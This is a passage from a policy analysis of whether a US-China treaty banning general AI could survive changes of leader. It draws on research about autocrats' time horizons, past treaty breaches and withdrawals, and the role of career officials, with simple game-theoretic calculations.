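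Some economists doubt that secure rulers think like owners. Tyler Cowen's blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) points to Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who did not behave like profit-maximisers. Olson himself says that autocrats spend heavily on military power, prestige and larger territories. A ruler with those tastes might be more eager to win the AI race if they expected to have many years in power to enjoy the victory.

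Olson and three co-authors tested the theory in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996). They compared autocrats' time in power with six measures of how safe property and contracts were, such as risk ratings for foreign investors and the share of money kept in banks rather than in cash. Within the same country, five of the six measures improved significantly the longer an autocrat held power, but only one improved with an elected leader's time in office.

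Good policies might also keep autocrats in power, which would produce the same pattern. Clague and colleagues found no clear sign of this, but their attempt to correct for it gave mixed results. Polishchuk (2015), in *Ruling elites' rotation and asset ownership*, describes the wider evidence as mixed too. One study links long-serving autocrats to better institutions, while another finds less secure property rights where governments change less often. Clague and colleagues also left most communist countries out of their sample. A ruler who respects property collects more tax as a result, but keeping a treaty with a rival brings in no revenue.

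Wright (2008), in *To Invest or Insure?*, argues that dictators who expect to stay in power invest foreign aid in public goods, while those who expect to fall spend it on repression, payments to opponents and their own savings. Across dictatorships in 71 developing countries from 1961 to 2001, aid was associated with economic growth where dictators had long time horizons and with a shrinking economy where they had short ones.

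Kilby and Kline (2012), in *To Invest or Insure?*, a comment with the same main title, reran the analysis and found that the benefit of aid under dictators with long horizons depended on two observations from Jordan. Without them, aid had no effect under those dictators but still did harm under dictators with short horizons. So there is better evidence that insecurity makes rulers short-sighted than that security makes them far-sighted.

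### How long autocrats last

The tenure figures given earlier imply the following yearly hazards. The last column assumes a selfish leader, the textbook payoffs and a δ of 0.97.

| Leader | Exit hazard per year | Largest prize the leader would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | about 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Average autocrat | about 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Absolute monarch | about 0.06 | 13.3 |

*Property rights in dictatorships* finds that monarchies protect property better than other dictatorships do. It attributes this to dynastic succession, which lets rulers and their allies expect to keep their positions.

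An autocrat's first years are more dangerous than these averages suggest. According to Clague and colleagues, an autocrat between 1948 and 1982 had a 32% chance of facing a coup attempt in the first year in power and a 20% chance in the second. The chance was below 10% in most years after the sixth. Many attempts fail, so these figures are not the chances of losing power, but a new dictator may well have a time horizon no longer than an elected president's.

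Clague and colleagues attribute the decline to coordination among officers. An officer obeys the ruler because he expects other officers to obey, and that expectation gets stronger the longer the ruler has been giving orders. The decline could also occur because the weakest rulers fall first. Burke's finding that years already served make no significant difference fits the second explanation better.

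The main threat to dictators usually comes from the people around them. Among dictators who served between 1946 and 2008, about two thirds lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those.

Natural death ends far fewer reigns. Political Violence at a Glance's *The king is dead long live the king* (2015) counts 154 deaths in office between 1875 and 2004, about 8% of exits by leaders of every kind. Clague and colleagues argue that old age shortens a ruler's time horizon less than one might expect, since even an 80-year-old American man has more than five years left on average. They also note that a ruler can usefully spend much more on preventing a coup than on preventing death.

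An autocratic regime usually survives its leader's death. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a summary of their work, reports that the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. Good Authority gives the example of Uzbekistan, where Islam Karimov died in 2016. Under the constitution, power should have passed to the chairman of the Senate, but it went to someone else with very little disruption.

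In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz warn that treating every leader's fall as the fall of a regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50%. A ruling party can therefore have a much longer time horizon than its leader. Clague and colleagues mention Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, where presidents served a single six-year term but the party's leaders could plan for decades.

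### When keeping the ban makes a coup more likely

Unlike an elected leader, who may lose office for breaking the ban, an autocrat may lose power for keeping it. Clague and colleagues point out that an autocrat's survival usually depends on the army, the police and a few powerful allies, and that buying their loyalty takes money. Generals who want AI weapons might resent a ban, and a forbidden programme could provide the weapons and the money.

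Nikita Khrushchev is a possible precedent. In 1960 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 1.2 million men. The cuts made him enemies in the army, and in 1964 his colleagues removed him. They had many other grievances, so the cuts may not have been decisive.

Let $h_K$ be the yearly exit hazard while the leader keeps the ban and $h_B$ the hazard after a breach. Write $x_K=\delta(1-h_K)$ and $x_B=\delta(1-h_B)$ for the two effective discount factors. A leader who values office at Ψ a year and ignores everything after leaving it complies if

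$$(R+\Psi)\frac{x_K}{1-x_K}-(P+\Psi)\frac{x_B}{1-x_B}\ge T-R.$$

The left side is the value of future years in office under the ban, minus the value of future years in office during a race. If the hazards are equal, Ψ cancels and this becomes the condition derived earlier for the selfish leader. The table assumes a δ of 0.97, an office value of 10 and a hazard of 10% while the ban holds.

| Exit hazard after a breach | Largest prize refused if a race is ordinary (P = 2) | Largest prize refused if a race is a disaster (P = −6) |
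|---|---|---|
| 8% | None | 59 |
| 9% | None | 62 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 65 |
| 12% | 22 | 69 |

"None" means that the leader would break the ban even if the country gained nothing immediately. If the race is ordinary, a breach that cuts the hazard from 10% to about 9.2% is enough for the leader to take the ordinary prize of 4. If the race is a disaster, the hazard would have to fall to about 1.4%. So a ruler who fears superintelligence might resist the generals, but one who doesn't could give up the ban for slightly better job security.

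Residual concern also helps. A leader who gave full weight to the years after office would breach for the ordinary prize in an ordinary race only if doing so cut the hazard to about 6.3%. However, Ψ may be far larger for a dictator than for an elected leader, because leaders who fall to a coup seldom escape punishment.

The effect can also work in the ban's favour. *Cooperative Autocracies* finds that autocrats survive longer in office when they adopt treaties limiting what governments can take from foreign investors, and that they benefit more than democratic leaders do. This may be partly because secure rulers are more willing to sign. These treaties also attract money that a ruler can use, which an AI ban would do only if other countries paid for compliance.

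Insecure rulers might respond well to such payments. LSE's *Foreign aid encourages trade liberalization when given to politically insecure leaders* (2015) summarises research in which aid led such leaders to liberalise trade. China is too rich for aid to matter much, but payments might influence a smaller autocracy that hosts large data centres. The payments would have to continue for as long as the ban did.

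### Xi Jinping and the 2027 congress

Chinese presidents could serve only two five-year terms until a constitutional amendment removed the limit in 2018. HeadTopics' *시진핑, 2027년 당대회서 4연임 유력…중국 권력 구조 변화*, a Korean news summary, calls the amendment the decisive step towards Xi's long rule. The presidency is the less powerful of his two main posts, and the party leadership never had a formal limit.

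At the end of October 2026, the party's Central Committee decided to hold the next congress in the second half of 2027. The Straits Times' *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* says observers widely expect Xi to secure a fourth term there. A fourth term would keep him in power until 2032, twenty years after he took over. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese Communist Party's fifth plenum* reports that analysts think he might take the title of party chairman, which Mao held.

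Xi will be 74 at the congress and has no designated heir, as Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) reports. Fakti.bg's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for* summarises an article by the Chinese writer Deng Yuwen, who thinks a recognised successor is unlikely to emerge before the congress, although officials born in the 1970s are moving into senior posts. Olson's theory suggests that rulers avoid settling the succession because any group strong enough to install the next ruler could also remove the present one. But Olson also thinks a ruler without an heir has less reason to care about the distant future.

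Xi has meanwhile removed much of the leadership around him. Chen Gang, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the party had expelled about a fifth of the Central Committee's full members. Only Xi and one general are still active on the seven-member commission that commands the armed forces. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the purges have made Xi safer. The purges have removed people who might have organised against him, but they may also have given the survivors a reason to try.

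Even a fourth term for Xi would end about three years before Plan A's full pause begins in 2035. He would need a fifth term to be in charge when the pause starts and a sixth to be in charge when it ends in 2040, the year he turns 87. China's compliance would therefore probably depend on a successor who is not yet known.

The party could still have a longer time horizon than one ageing leader. Gehlbach and Keefer (2007), in *Investment Without Democracy*, argue that well-organised ruling parties help autocrats make credible commitments to investors, because party members can act together if the ruler tries to seize their investments. HeadTopics reports that Chinese leaders after Mao developed collective leadership and limits on tenure, and that power has become concentrated in one person under Xi. If Gehlbach and Keefer's argument also applies to treaties, the changes that lengthened Xi's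 time horizon may have made China's promises less credible. This is only an inference, since their study is about private investment and the news reports are about Chinese domestic politics.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Leaders who stay in power for a long time can still break the treaties they sign. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Communist Party from 1964 until he died in 1982. In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. But his government greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that it set up in the early 1970s. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

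Changes of leader did not stop the programme either. Three Soviet general secretaries died in office between November 1982 and March 1985, and the work continued under their successors. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The convention had no inspectors. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not restart its programme.

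A patient government can rationally cheat under these conditions. With the textbook payoffs, a country with a δ of 0.97 would refuse a prize of up to 35 if the other side responded within a year. If the response took fifteen years, it would cheat for any prize above about 4.7.

Soviet leaders may not have thought of their programme as cheating. Some former officials later said they had assumed the Americans were secretly breaking the convention too. In that case, the Soviet Union was responding to an imagined breach, and inspections on both sides might have removed the reason for the programme.

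The same leaders complied better when the other side could check. In May 1972, Brezhnev and President Nixon agreed to limit their long-range missiles, which satellites could count, and the Soviet Union broadly kept to those limits. It did break the accompanying treaty on missile defences by building a radar station near Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites found it in 1983 and the Soviet government later agreed to dismantle it. Both cases involved the same leader and rival, but the weapons differed in military value as well as visibility, so the comparison is not a clean test. It still suggests that monitoring matters more than how long a leader expects to rule.

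Large data centres are as easy to see from space as missile silos, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are running a permitted narrow tool or training a forbidden system. A ban with China would therefore need inspectors inside the buildings, however long Xi stays in power.

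## What new leaders do with agreements they inherit

During a thirty-year ban between the United States and China, the two countries would probably change leaders about eight times in total. This assumes that American presidents keep leaving office at their post-war rate of 0.18 a year and that Chinese leaders leave at 0.1 a year, the average for autocrats. Most of the leaders who had to keep the ban would have played no part in signing it.

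### How cooperation can outlast the people involved

Organisations with changing members face the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone about to retire gains nothing from the organisation's future, and so has little reason to keep working for it. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argues that people with limited careers still cooperate more than they would in a one-off game, as long as the organisation itself has no end date.

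In a simple example, an office has five officials who each serve for five years, with one retiring every year. Working takes effort worth 1 and produces 2, which all five share equally, so nobody would work just for their own share of 0.4. By custom, everyone works except the official in their last year, and if anyone else stops, everybody stops. In an ordinary year, an official receives 1.6 from the work of four people, which leaves 0.6 after subtracting their own effort. In their last year, they receive 1.6 without working.

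An official who stops working early gains 0.6 that year but loses the payoff from every later year, including the 1.6 at the end. With these figures, officials at every stage keep working if their discount factor (δ) is at least about 0.49, even if they have no residual concern (ω) for what happens after they retire. Their reward is a last year in which they don't have to work. The colleagues who stay work to support it because they expect younger colleagues to do the same for them later.

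Cremer also shows that it can be optimal to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. The example suggests why, since with a δ of 0.97, a new official would lose 3.1 by stopping, while an official with one year left would lose only about half as much.

Games of this kind are called overlapping-generations games. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves that a succession of people with limited terms can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if their terms and the overlaps between them are long enough. Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, reaches related results but, unlike Kandori, requires roughly that the group can reward or punish one player without treating the others the same way.

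### One president at a time

This theory fits national leaders badly. The United States has only one president at a time, so no colleague in the same job stays on to reward a president who leaves. Chinese leaders' terms overlap with the president's, so they can cooperate until the president's last day, but they have little to offer a president who has left. The office in the example can also function with one official in five idle. But if each president could ignore the ban in their final year, the United States could develop forbidden systems at least once every eight years, and one such year might be decisive.

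A political party resembles the office more closely. Younger politicians who hope to govern under the ban could reward a departing president who kept it, for instance by backing the president's preferred successor. This works only if the party wants the ban to last. The theory also fits the Chinese Communist Party's earlier collective leadership better than Xi Jinping's personal rule.

Cremer's point about arduous tasks suggests that a ban should schedule its most burdensome duties, such as dismantling data centres, for the start of each presidential term, when the president has the most time left to benefit from China's cooperation in return. But present bias makes the same president want to leave those duties to the next term.

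New leaders also lack their predecessors' first-hand knowledge of how the other country behaved. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) models games between organisations in which each person replaces a predecessor and has seen nothing that happened before they arrived. A new American president would have to rely on officials' accounts of whether China had kept the ban, and might not trust them. The problem would be worst if both countries changed leaders at about the same time. If Xi stepped down at the party congress due in 2032 and Americans elected a new president that November, both new leaders would take office within a few months of each other.

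Lagunoff and Matsui assume that each person has the same preferences as their predecessor, but American presidents often don't. Ten of the thirteen changes of president since January 1953 put the other party in power, including the last six in a row.

### A new person or a new coalition

Political scientists have tested whether it matters who the new leader's supporters are. A leader's supporting coalition consists of the groups in society the leader relies on to win and keep power. In the United States, the coalition stayed largely the same when George H. W. Bush succeeded Ronald Reagan in 1989, but it changed when Bill Clinton succeeded Bush in 1993.

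Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. They identified leaders who came to power with different supporters from their predecessors, then checked whether those leaders' countries broke alliances before the scheduled end. A change in supporters was associated with breaking an alliance early in countries that were not democracies, but had no effect in democracies.

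One explanation is that treaties and legislatures hold democracies to their alliances. In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015) studied how countries vote in the United Nations General Assembly, which leaders can change much more easily than an alliance. They again found that a new coalition led to a change in policy, especially outside democracies. These votes don't bind anyone, so legal obligations can't fully explain why democracies are more consistent.

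*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the work to alliances, UN votes, economic sanctions and trade. Its data cover countries with more than half a million people from 1919 to 2018. Democracies were more consistent than non-democracies in alliances, UN votes and sanctions. In trade, a new coalition made policy change more likely in both democracies and non-democracies.

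Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, an interview about the book, gives two reasons why foreign policy stays consistent in democracies. The first is that democratic leaders need so many supporters that successive coalitions usually overlap, and both leaders have to appeal to the median voter. A military ruler, by contrast, may depend on a small group that has almost nothing in common with the previous ruler's supporters. The second is that democratic leaders who want a change have to get it past legislatures, courts and officials.

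The difference between trade and the other areas matters for an AI ban. Leeds and Mattes chose the four areas partly because they vary in how sharply they divide society. Trade deals have obvious winners and losers, while few voters follow UN votes. A ban, like an alliance, would be a formal security agreement, but its domestic politics would be more like those of trade, because technology firms, their workers and investors would all know what it was costing them. The reassuring result about democratic alliances may therefore not apply to a ban.

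These findings are also averages over a century in which American parties were often less divided than they are now. Mattes warns that polarisation could undo the pattern, especially if each party wants to reverse whatever the other has done. A president might then leave the ban mainly because the other party had signed it.

The result about non-democracies is a warning for China, but it is hard to apply. A new general secretary might rely on the same generals, officials and provincial leaders as Xi, or might come to power by defeating them. If the coalition stayed the same, the evidence would give little reason to expect a breach. The study of alliances also cannot fully separate the effect of a new coalition from the effect of the turmoil that often brings one to power outside democracies. A coup or revolution might lead a country to break its alliances for reasons other than the change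 in coalition.

A change of coalition can also help countries cooperate. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* finds that when one of two rival countries gets a leader with a different source of support, the rivalry becomes much more likely to end. The United States and China are rivals, so turnover that endangers an existing ban might also make it possible to agree on a ban or to repair one after a breach.

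### Why countries leave, and how often they return

Countries openly leave agreements less often than news coverage suggests. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) summarise their study of exits from 534 organisations. They searched news archives for each exit and found 387 voluntary withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries. The annual number has not risen in recent years.

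The brief does not give a yearly withdrawal rate per membership, but a rough estimate is possible. If all countries together held 2,000 memberships in an average year, which is probably too few, a given membership would have had less than a 0.2% chance of ending in withdrawal each year and about a 5% chance over thirty years.

An AI ban would almost certainly be at greater risk than that. Most international organisations require little of their members, and a country can ignore one, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization, without leaving it. The United States has also withdrawn from more organisations than any other country.

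Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think countries usually withdraw from organisations to force a change in the rules. A government is more likely to leave if its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or if it is losing power and expects to have less influence later. Populism and nationalism are not systematically linked to withdrawal. Countries are also no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, which is mildly encouraging for a ban that would need inspectors.

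In Gan's model, the leading country's position weakens during a pause. An American president who saw that happening under a ban might threaten to leave while the threat still carried weight. In 2018, President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He withdrew the threat after winning better terms for the United States.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that countries do not carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. But if the United States threatened to leave a ban on general AI, China could not safely assume that it would stay. The postal union had nothing to lose by waiting to see what Trump would do, but a government that expected a race would have a reason to start early, so a threat meant to improve the terms could end the agreement.

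About half of the countries that withdraw later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, under Reagan and came back in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and in 2025 announced that it would leave a third time at the end of December 2026. The first absence lasted nearly two decades and did no permanent damage to UNESCO's purpose. But a country that left an AI ban for even two or three years might have enough time to build the general AI that the ban was meant to prevent.

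The largest set of recent departures is also American. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that few of these are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations that the United States belongs to. Formal membership seems to have offered some protection, though they can only guess why.

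### Four American commitments

Averages over many countries don't show how a change of president can affect a single agreement. The next table lists three agreements that President Trump left and, for comparison, one commitment that every president since 1992 has kept. The third column gives the number of changes of president between the start of each commitment and the first president who left it.

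| Commitment | American commitment began | Changes of president survived | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | None | United States left in May 2018; UN sanctions returned in September 2025 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 2016 | None | United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026 |
| Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights | Signed in 1992 | Three | United States left in November 2020 and remains outside; Russia left in December 2021 |
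| Moratorium on nuclear test explosions | 1992 | Six | Still kept |

President Obama brought the United States into the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement, and Donald Trump, his successor from the other party, withdrew from both. Trump had campaigned against them, so his voters had no reason to punish him for breaking a promise. He left the Iran deal even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits.

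Iran at first stayed within the limits and began to exceed them about a year later. President Biden wanted to restore the deal, and his officials spent well over a year in indirect talks. By then, Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67%, and its scientists had gained experience with better centrifuges, which no agreement could undo. Iran also asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which Biden could not give. Leader-specific punishment relies on a new leader to restore cooperation, but Biden could not do so, partly because everyone knew his successor might leave the deal too.

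Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement on his first day in office but did not return to the Open Skies Treaty. A change of party thus brought the United States back into only one of the three agreements, and only for five years. The other members of the Paris Agreement stayed when the United States first left, but China would have a much stronger reason to follow the United States out of an AI ban.

The nuclear test moratorium is the more hopeful case. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. George H. W. Bush then reluctantly signed a temporary halt that Congress had put in a larger bill, and Clinton extended the halt. The Senate rejected a permanent treaty in 1999, but no later president has resumed explosive testing, even though all six changes of president since 1992 brought in the other party.

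The moratorium lasted partly because it suited the United States. It had already carried out more than a thousand tests, far more than any other country, and could maintain its weapons with computer models and laboratory experiments. If the United States resumed testing, Russia and China would probably do so too, and China would have more to learn from new explosions. In the terms of the basic game, many presidents probably preferred mutual restraint to a return to testing even without counting future payoffs, so the temptation to break the moratorium was small.

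A nuclear test is also hard to hide, since earthquake sensors around the world can detect all but the smallest explosions. American officials have accused Russia and China of secretly carrying out very small tests, but the United States has not resumed test explosions in response. A president would find the same suspicion much harder to tolerate under an AI ban, because a secret training run might bring a decisive advantage rather than the limited one a small nuclear test brings.

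In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. A few days later, his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The US moratorium on explosive nuclear tests survived, but the episode shows that a president who dislikes a long-standing commitment may face few obstacles to ending it.

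Six changes of president without an exit are also too few to show that the risk of exit is low. If the chance of exit at each change had been 39%, the moratorium would still have had a 5% chance of surviving all six. A simple estimate that starts by treating every exit rate as equally likely puts the chance of exit at the next change at one in eight.

An AI ban could be made more like the moratorium by letting both countries keep powerful narrow tools, much as American laboratories kept their computer models. A president would then give up less by complying. The ban would be more like the Iran deal if one party saw it as a concession to a rival, which is Friedman's objection to Plan A.

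### American AI policy since 2023

AI policy has so far given no reason to expect more continuity than this. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations and to share the results of safety tests with the government. The order prohibited nothing, and its reporting threshold was a hundred times higher than the $10^{24}$ that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would prohibit. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

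The order is a poor guide to how long a treaty would last, because it required no foreign partner and no rival responded to its repeal. It does show that one political party can come to see even a reporting rule as the other party's policy.

American limits on selling advanced chips to China lasted better. The Biden administration introduced the main controls in October 2022, and Trump's second administration kept much of the system, although in December 2025 it decided to allow sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. This fits Mattes's expectation before the 2024 election that rivalry with China would constrain whoever won. But both parties support these limits because they hold China back, so their support is little evidence that both would accept a policy that also holds back the United States.

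Trump's own policy then changed without a change of president or a national election. He had begun by removing Biden's rules. In September 2026, however, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In the same month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

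Neither commitment limits what anyone may build, so a successor would not yet have much to break. The Biden administration also opened AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not become regular. Unless Trump leaves office early, the accord and the dialogue will go through their first change of president in January 2029, the year in which the two countries make their deal in Plan A.

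### How the risk adds up

If a ban has the same chance $p$ of ending at each change of leader, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of surviving $n$ changes is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The table uses the combined rate of 0.28 leadership changes a year for the United States and China. At that rate, there would be about three changes during Plan A's eleven years of managed restraint.

| Chance of exit at each change | 3 changes (about 11 years) | 8 changes (about 30 years) | 14 changes (about 50 years) |
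|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 66% | 49% |
| 10% | 73% | 43% | 23% |
| 20% | 51% | 17% | 4% |

The ban would have an even chance of lasting through eight changes of leader if its risk of ending at each were about 8%, and a 90% chance if that risk were about 1.3%. None of the evidence on alliances, withdrawals or past American agreements supports a figure that low for an agreement as costly as this one.

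The chance of exit is unlikely to be the same at each change of leader. Suppose that four of the eight changes bring the other American party to power, with a 15% chance of exit at each. The other four keep the same coalition in power, in Washington or Beijing, with a 2% chance at each. The ban then has a 48% chance of surviving all eight. Cutting the risk from a change of party to 5% would raise this to 75%, whereas eliminating the risk from the other four would raise it only to 52%. On these assumptions, winning the support of the American opposition matters far more than reassuring each new leader from the same coalition.

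The outcomes of successive leadership changes would not be independent either. Some bans would suit both countries and survive almost any succession, as the test moratorium has, while others would be fragile throughout. If a ban is equally likely to be a sturdy one, with a 5% risk of ending at each change, or a fragile one, with a 20% risk, the average risk at the first change is 12.5%. If the ban survives four changes, it is probably the sturdy kind, and the estimated risk at the fifth falls to about 10%. People could become more confident in a ban as it aged, though only slowly. A sudden advance in AI could also raise the risk at every later change.

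These risks also weaken the present leader's reason to comply. With a 10% chance of exit at each change and 0.28 changes a year, the ban has about a 2.8% chance of ending each year. Even a country that gives the future its full weight, with a δ of 0.97, would then have an effective discount factor of about 0.94. With the textbook payoffs, the largest prize it would refuse falls from 35 to about 19. With a 20% chance of exit at each change, it falls to about 14.

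## Civil servants, legislatures and exit rules

A president who wants to break an AI ban needs money, engineers, lawyers and officials who will keep quiet, and many of these people will still be in their jobs after the president leaves. Institutions can lead even an impatient leader to keep the ban by making a breach less rewarding or easier to detect, although they can't make the leader care more about the future.

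The earlier condition for keeping the ban was $x^L \ge (T-R)/(T-P)$, where $x$ is the leader's effective discount factor and $L$ is the other side's response time. The ban also has some chance $p$ of ending at each change of leader. Institutions can affect $T$, $L$ and $p$.

| | Temptation (T) | Response delay (L) | Chance of exit at a change of leader (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who outlast leaders | Lower if they slow a secret programme | Shorter if they report it | Lower if new leaders rely on their advice |
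| Laws that several bodies must agree to repeal | Lower if companies fear prosecution | Little effect | Lower if Congress and the courts defend the law |
| Notice periods | No surprise advantage from a lawful exit | The other side can prepare before the exit | Lower mainly near the end of a term |

If obstacles at home cut the prize from 10 to 6, the selfish leader in the earlier examples would keep the ban as long as the other side responded within about fourteen months, rather than six months. In the earlier example with eight changes of leader, halving the 15% chance that the United States exits when the other party takes power would raise the ban's chance of surviving from 48% to 68%.

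### Officials who outlast their leaders

The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in 1993 that governments comply with most treaties partly out of routine. Once officials have turned a treaty into budgets, manuals and inspection schedules, compliance continues unless someone decides to stop it. An obscure agreement can survive because a new president has more urgent business, but an AI ban would be too prominent and too expensive to escape attention.

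The general evidence on career officials is favourable, but it does not show that they can hold a reluctant leader to a treaty. In *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, Sprinz and Tørstad (2026) reviewed 72 articles and concluded that the most obvious feature of countries with credible long-term policies is state capacity. They define this as a government's ability to enact and carry out short-term policies that match its long-term goals, so their conclusion is nearly true by definition. The political scientist David Lewis found in 2007 that American federal programmes run by career managers got better official performance ratings than those run by political appointees.

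The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency is a closer test. Congress created it in September 1961 to give arms control a permanent place in the American government. It lasted through seven changes of president, but it did not protect arms control from presidents who had lost interest in it. Its director, Gerard Smith, led the negotiations that produced the 1972 missile agreements with the Soviet Union. The Nixon administration then cut the agency's budget by about a third and replaced most of its senior officials. Reagan later appointed a director who was sceptical of arms control.

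Records and memories of the negotiations were more useful. In October 1985, the Reagan administration claimed that the 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed tests of new space-based systems. Earlier administrations had thought the treaty banned them. Smith and most of the other negotiators publicly disagreed with the new reading, and Senator Sam Nunn reached the same conclusion after studying the negotiating record. Congress then refused to pay for tests that the older reading ruled out, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. But the technology was years from working, so Reagan gave up much less than a president would by abandoning a nearly finished AI system.

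Clinton agreed in April 1997 to merge the agency into the State Department. At the time, he needed Jesse Helms, the senator who most wanted to abolish it, to allow a vote on a treaty banning chemical weapons. The merger took effect in April 1999, but the agency's yearly report on other countries' compliance continued because the law still required one. In December 2001, George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty on missile defences. An independent agency might have argued against this, but Bush could have overruled it.

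### When presidents can dismiss career officials

American presidents have recently gained more power over the kind of officials who would run a ban. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government dismiss about 8,000 career officials without giving a reason, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). Nearly all of them are in the highest grade of the ordinary civil service, and they have lost the right to appeal. Before the order, the president could dismiss at will only about 4,000 political appointees, out of about two million staff.

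The Office of Personnel Management's rule *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) set up the new category in February. The office had estimated that the change might affect 50,000 posts. The president could still add more, although officials told reporters that he had no immediate plans to, according to Reuters' *Trump signs order to make it easier to fire 8,000 federal workers* (2026). FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* reports that the posts already on the list include several chief information officer posts and other jobs involving cybersecurity and AI.

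The office's director, Scott Kupor, argues that voters elect the president, so officials must be willing to carry out the president's policies. Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy, replies that officials who fear dismissal will keep bad news to themselves. He points out that the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after the agency contradicted Trump's claim that American air strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. If a president wanted an excuse to leave an AI ban, an intelligence official might have to report that China was not cheating.

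Fear of dismissal could also help a president hide an American breach. Scher and colleagues list interviews and whistleblowers as ways to verify their proposed ban. Suppose that 500 officials know about a secret programme, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of exposing it to the other side. Together they would provide about 0.042 findings per month. In Gan's model, 0.032 is enough to deter a unitary government at the start of the pause. If fear halves each official's chance of speaking out, the rate falls to 0.021, which is too low to deter it. The officials affected by Trump's order keep their legal protection as whistleblowers, but their own agencies have to enforce it.

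Courts have resisted some of these changes. The administration has also dismissed officials, claiming that Article II of the Constitution gives the president full control of the executive branch. In June 2026, a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to such dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October, district judge Jesse Furman ruled that such dismissals violated both civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Higher courts may disagree, and the ruling does not settle whether the June order is legal.

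Congress can also protect what an agency does. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, it barred the Department of Homeland Security from substantially reducing the functions of the federal disaster agency, FEMA. In September 2026, a judge relied on that law to rule that a plan to halve FEMA's staff was unlawful (Los Angeles Times, *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts*, 2026). A similar law could protect American AI inspectors. But the FEMA ruling came most of a year after officials had ordered the plan, thousands of staff had already left, and the judge did not order a specific remedy. An AI inspectorate that stopped working for a year might miss an entire breach.

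### Officials who keep a banned programme alive

Officials who outlast their leaders can also prolong a breach, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. American officials have done so on a much smaller scale. After Nixon ordered the government in 1969 and 1970 to give up biological and toxin weapons, a CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. The agency's leaders discovered it only in 1975. A copy of a forbidden AI model would be much easier to hide.

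Agencies may also lobby against restrictions on technology they work with. In 1978, the directors of the two main American nuclear weapons laboratories urged President Carter not to accept a complete ban on nuclear tests, and he did not conclude one. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration won the laboratories' cooperation partly by paying for the computer models that replaced test explosions. Military and intelligence agencies would probably want general AI. Generous funding for narrow AI tools might reduce their opposition to a ban, but it would also keep experts and chips available for a breach of the ban.

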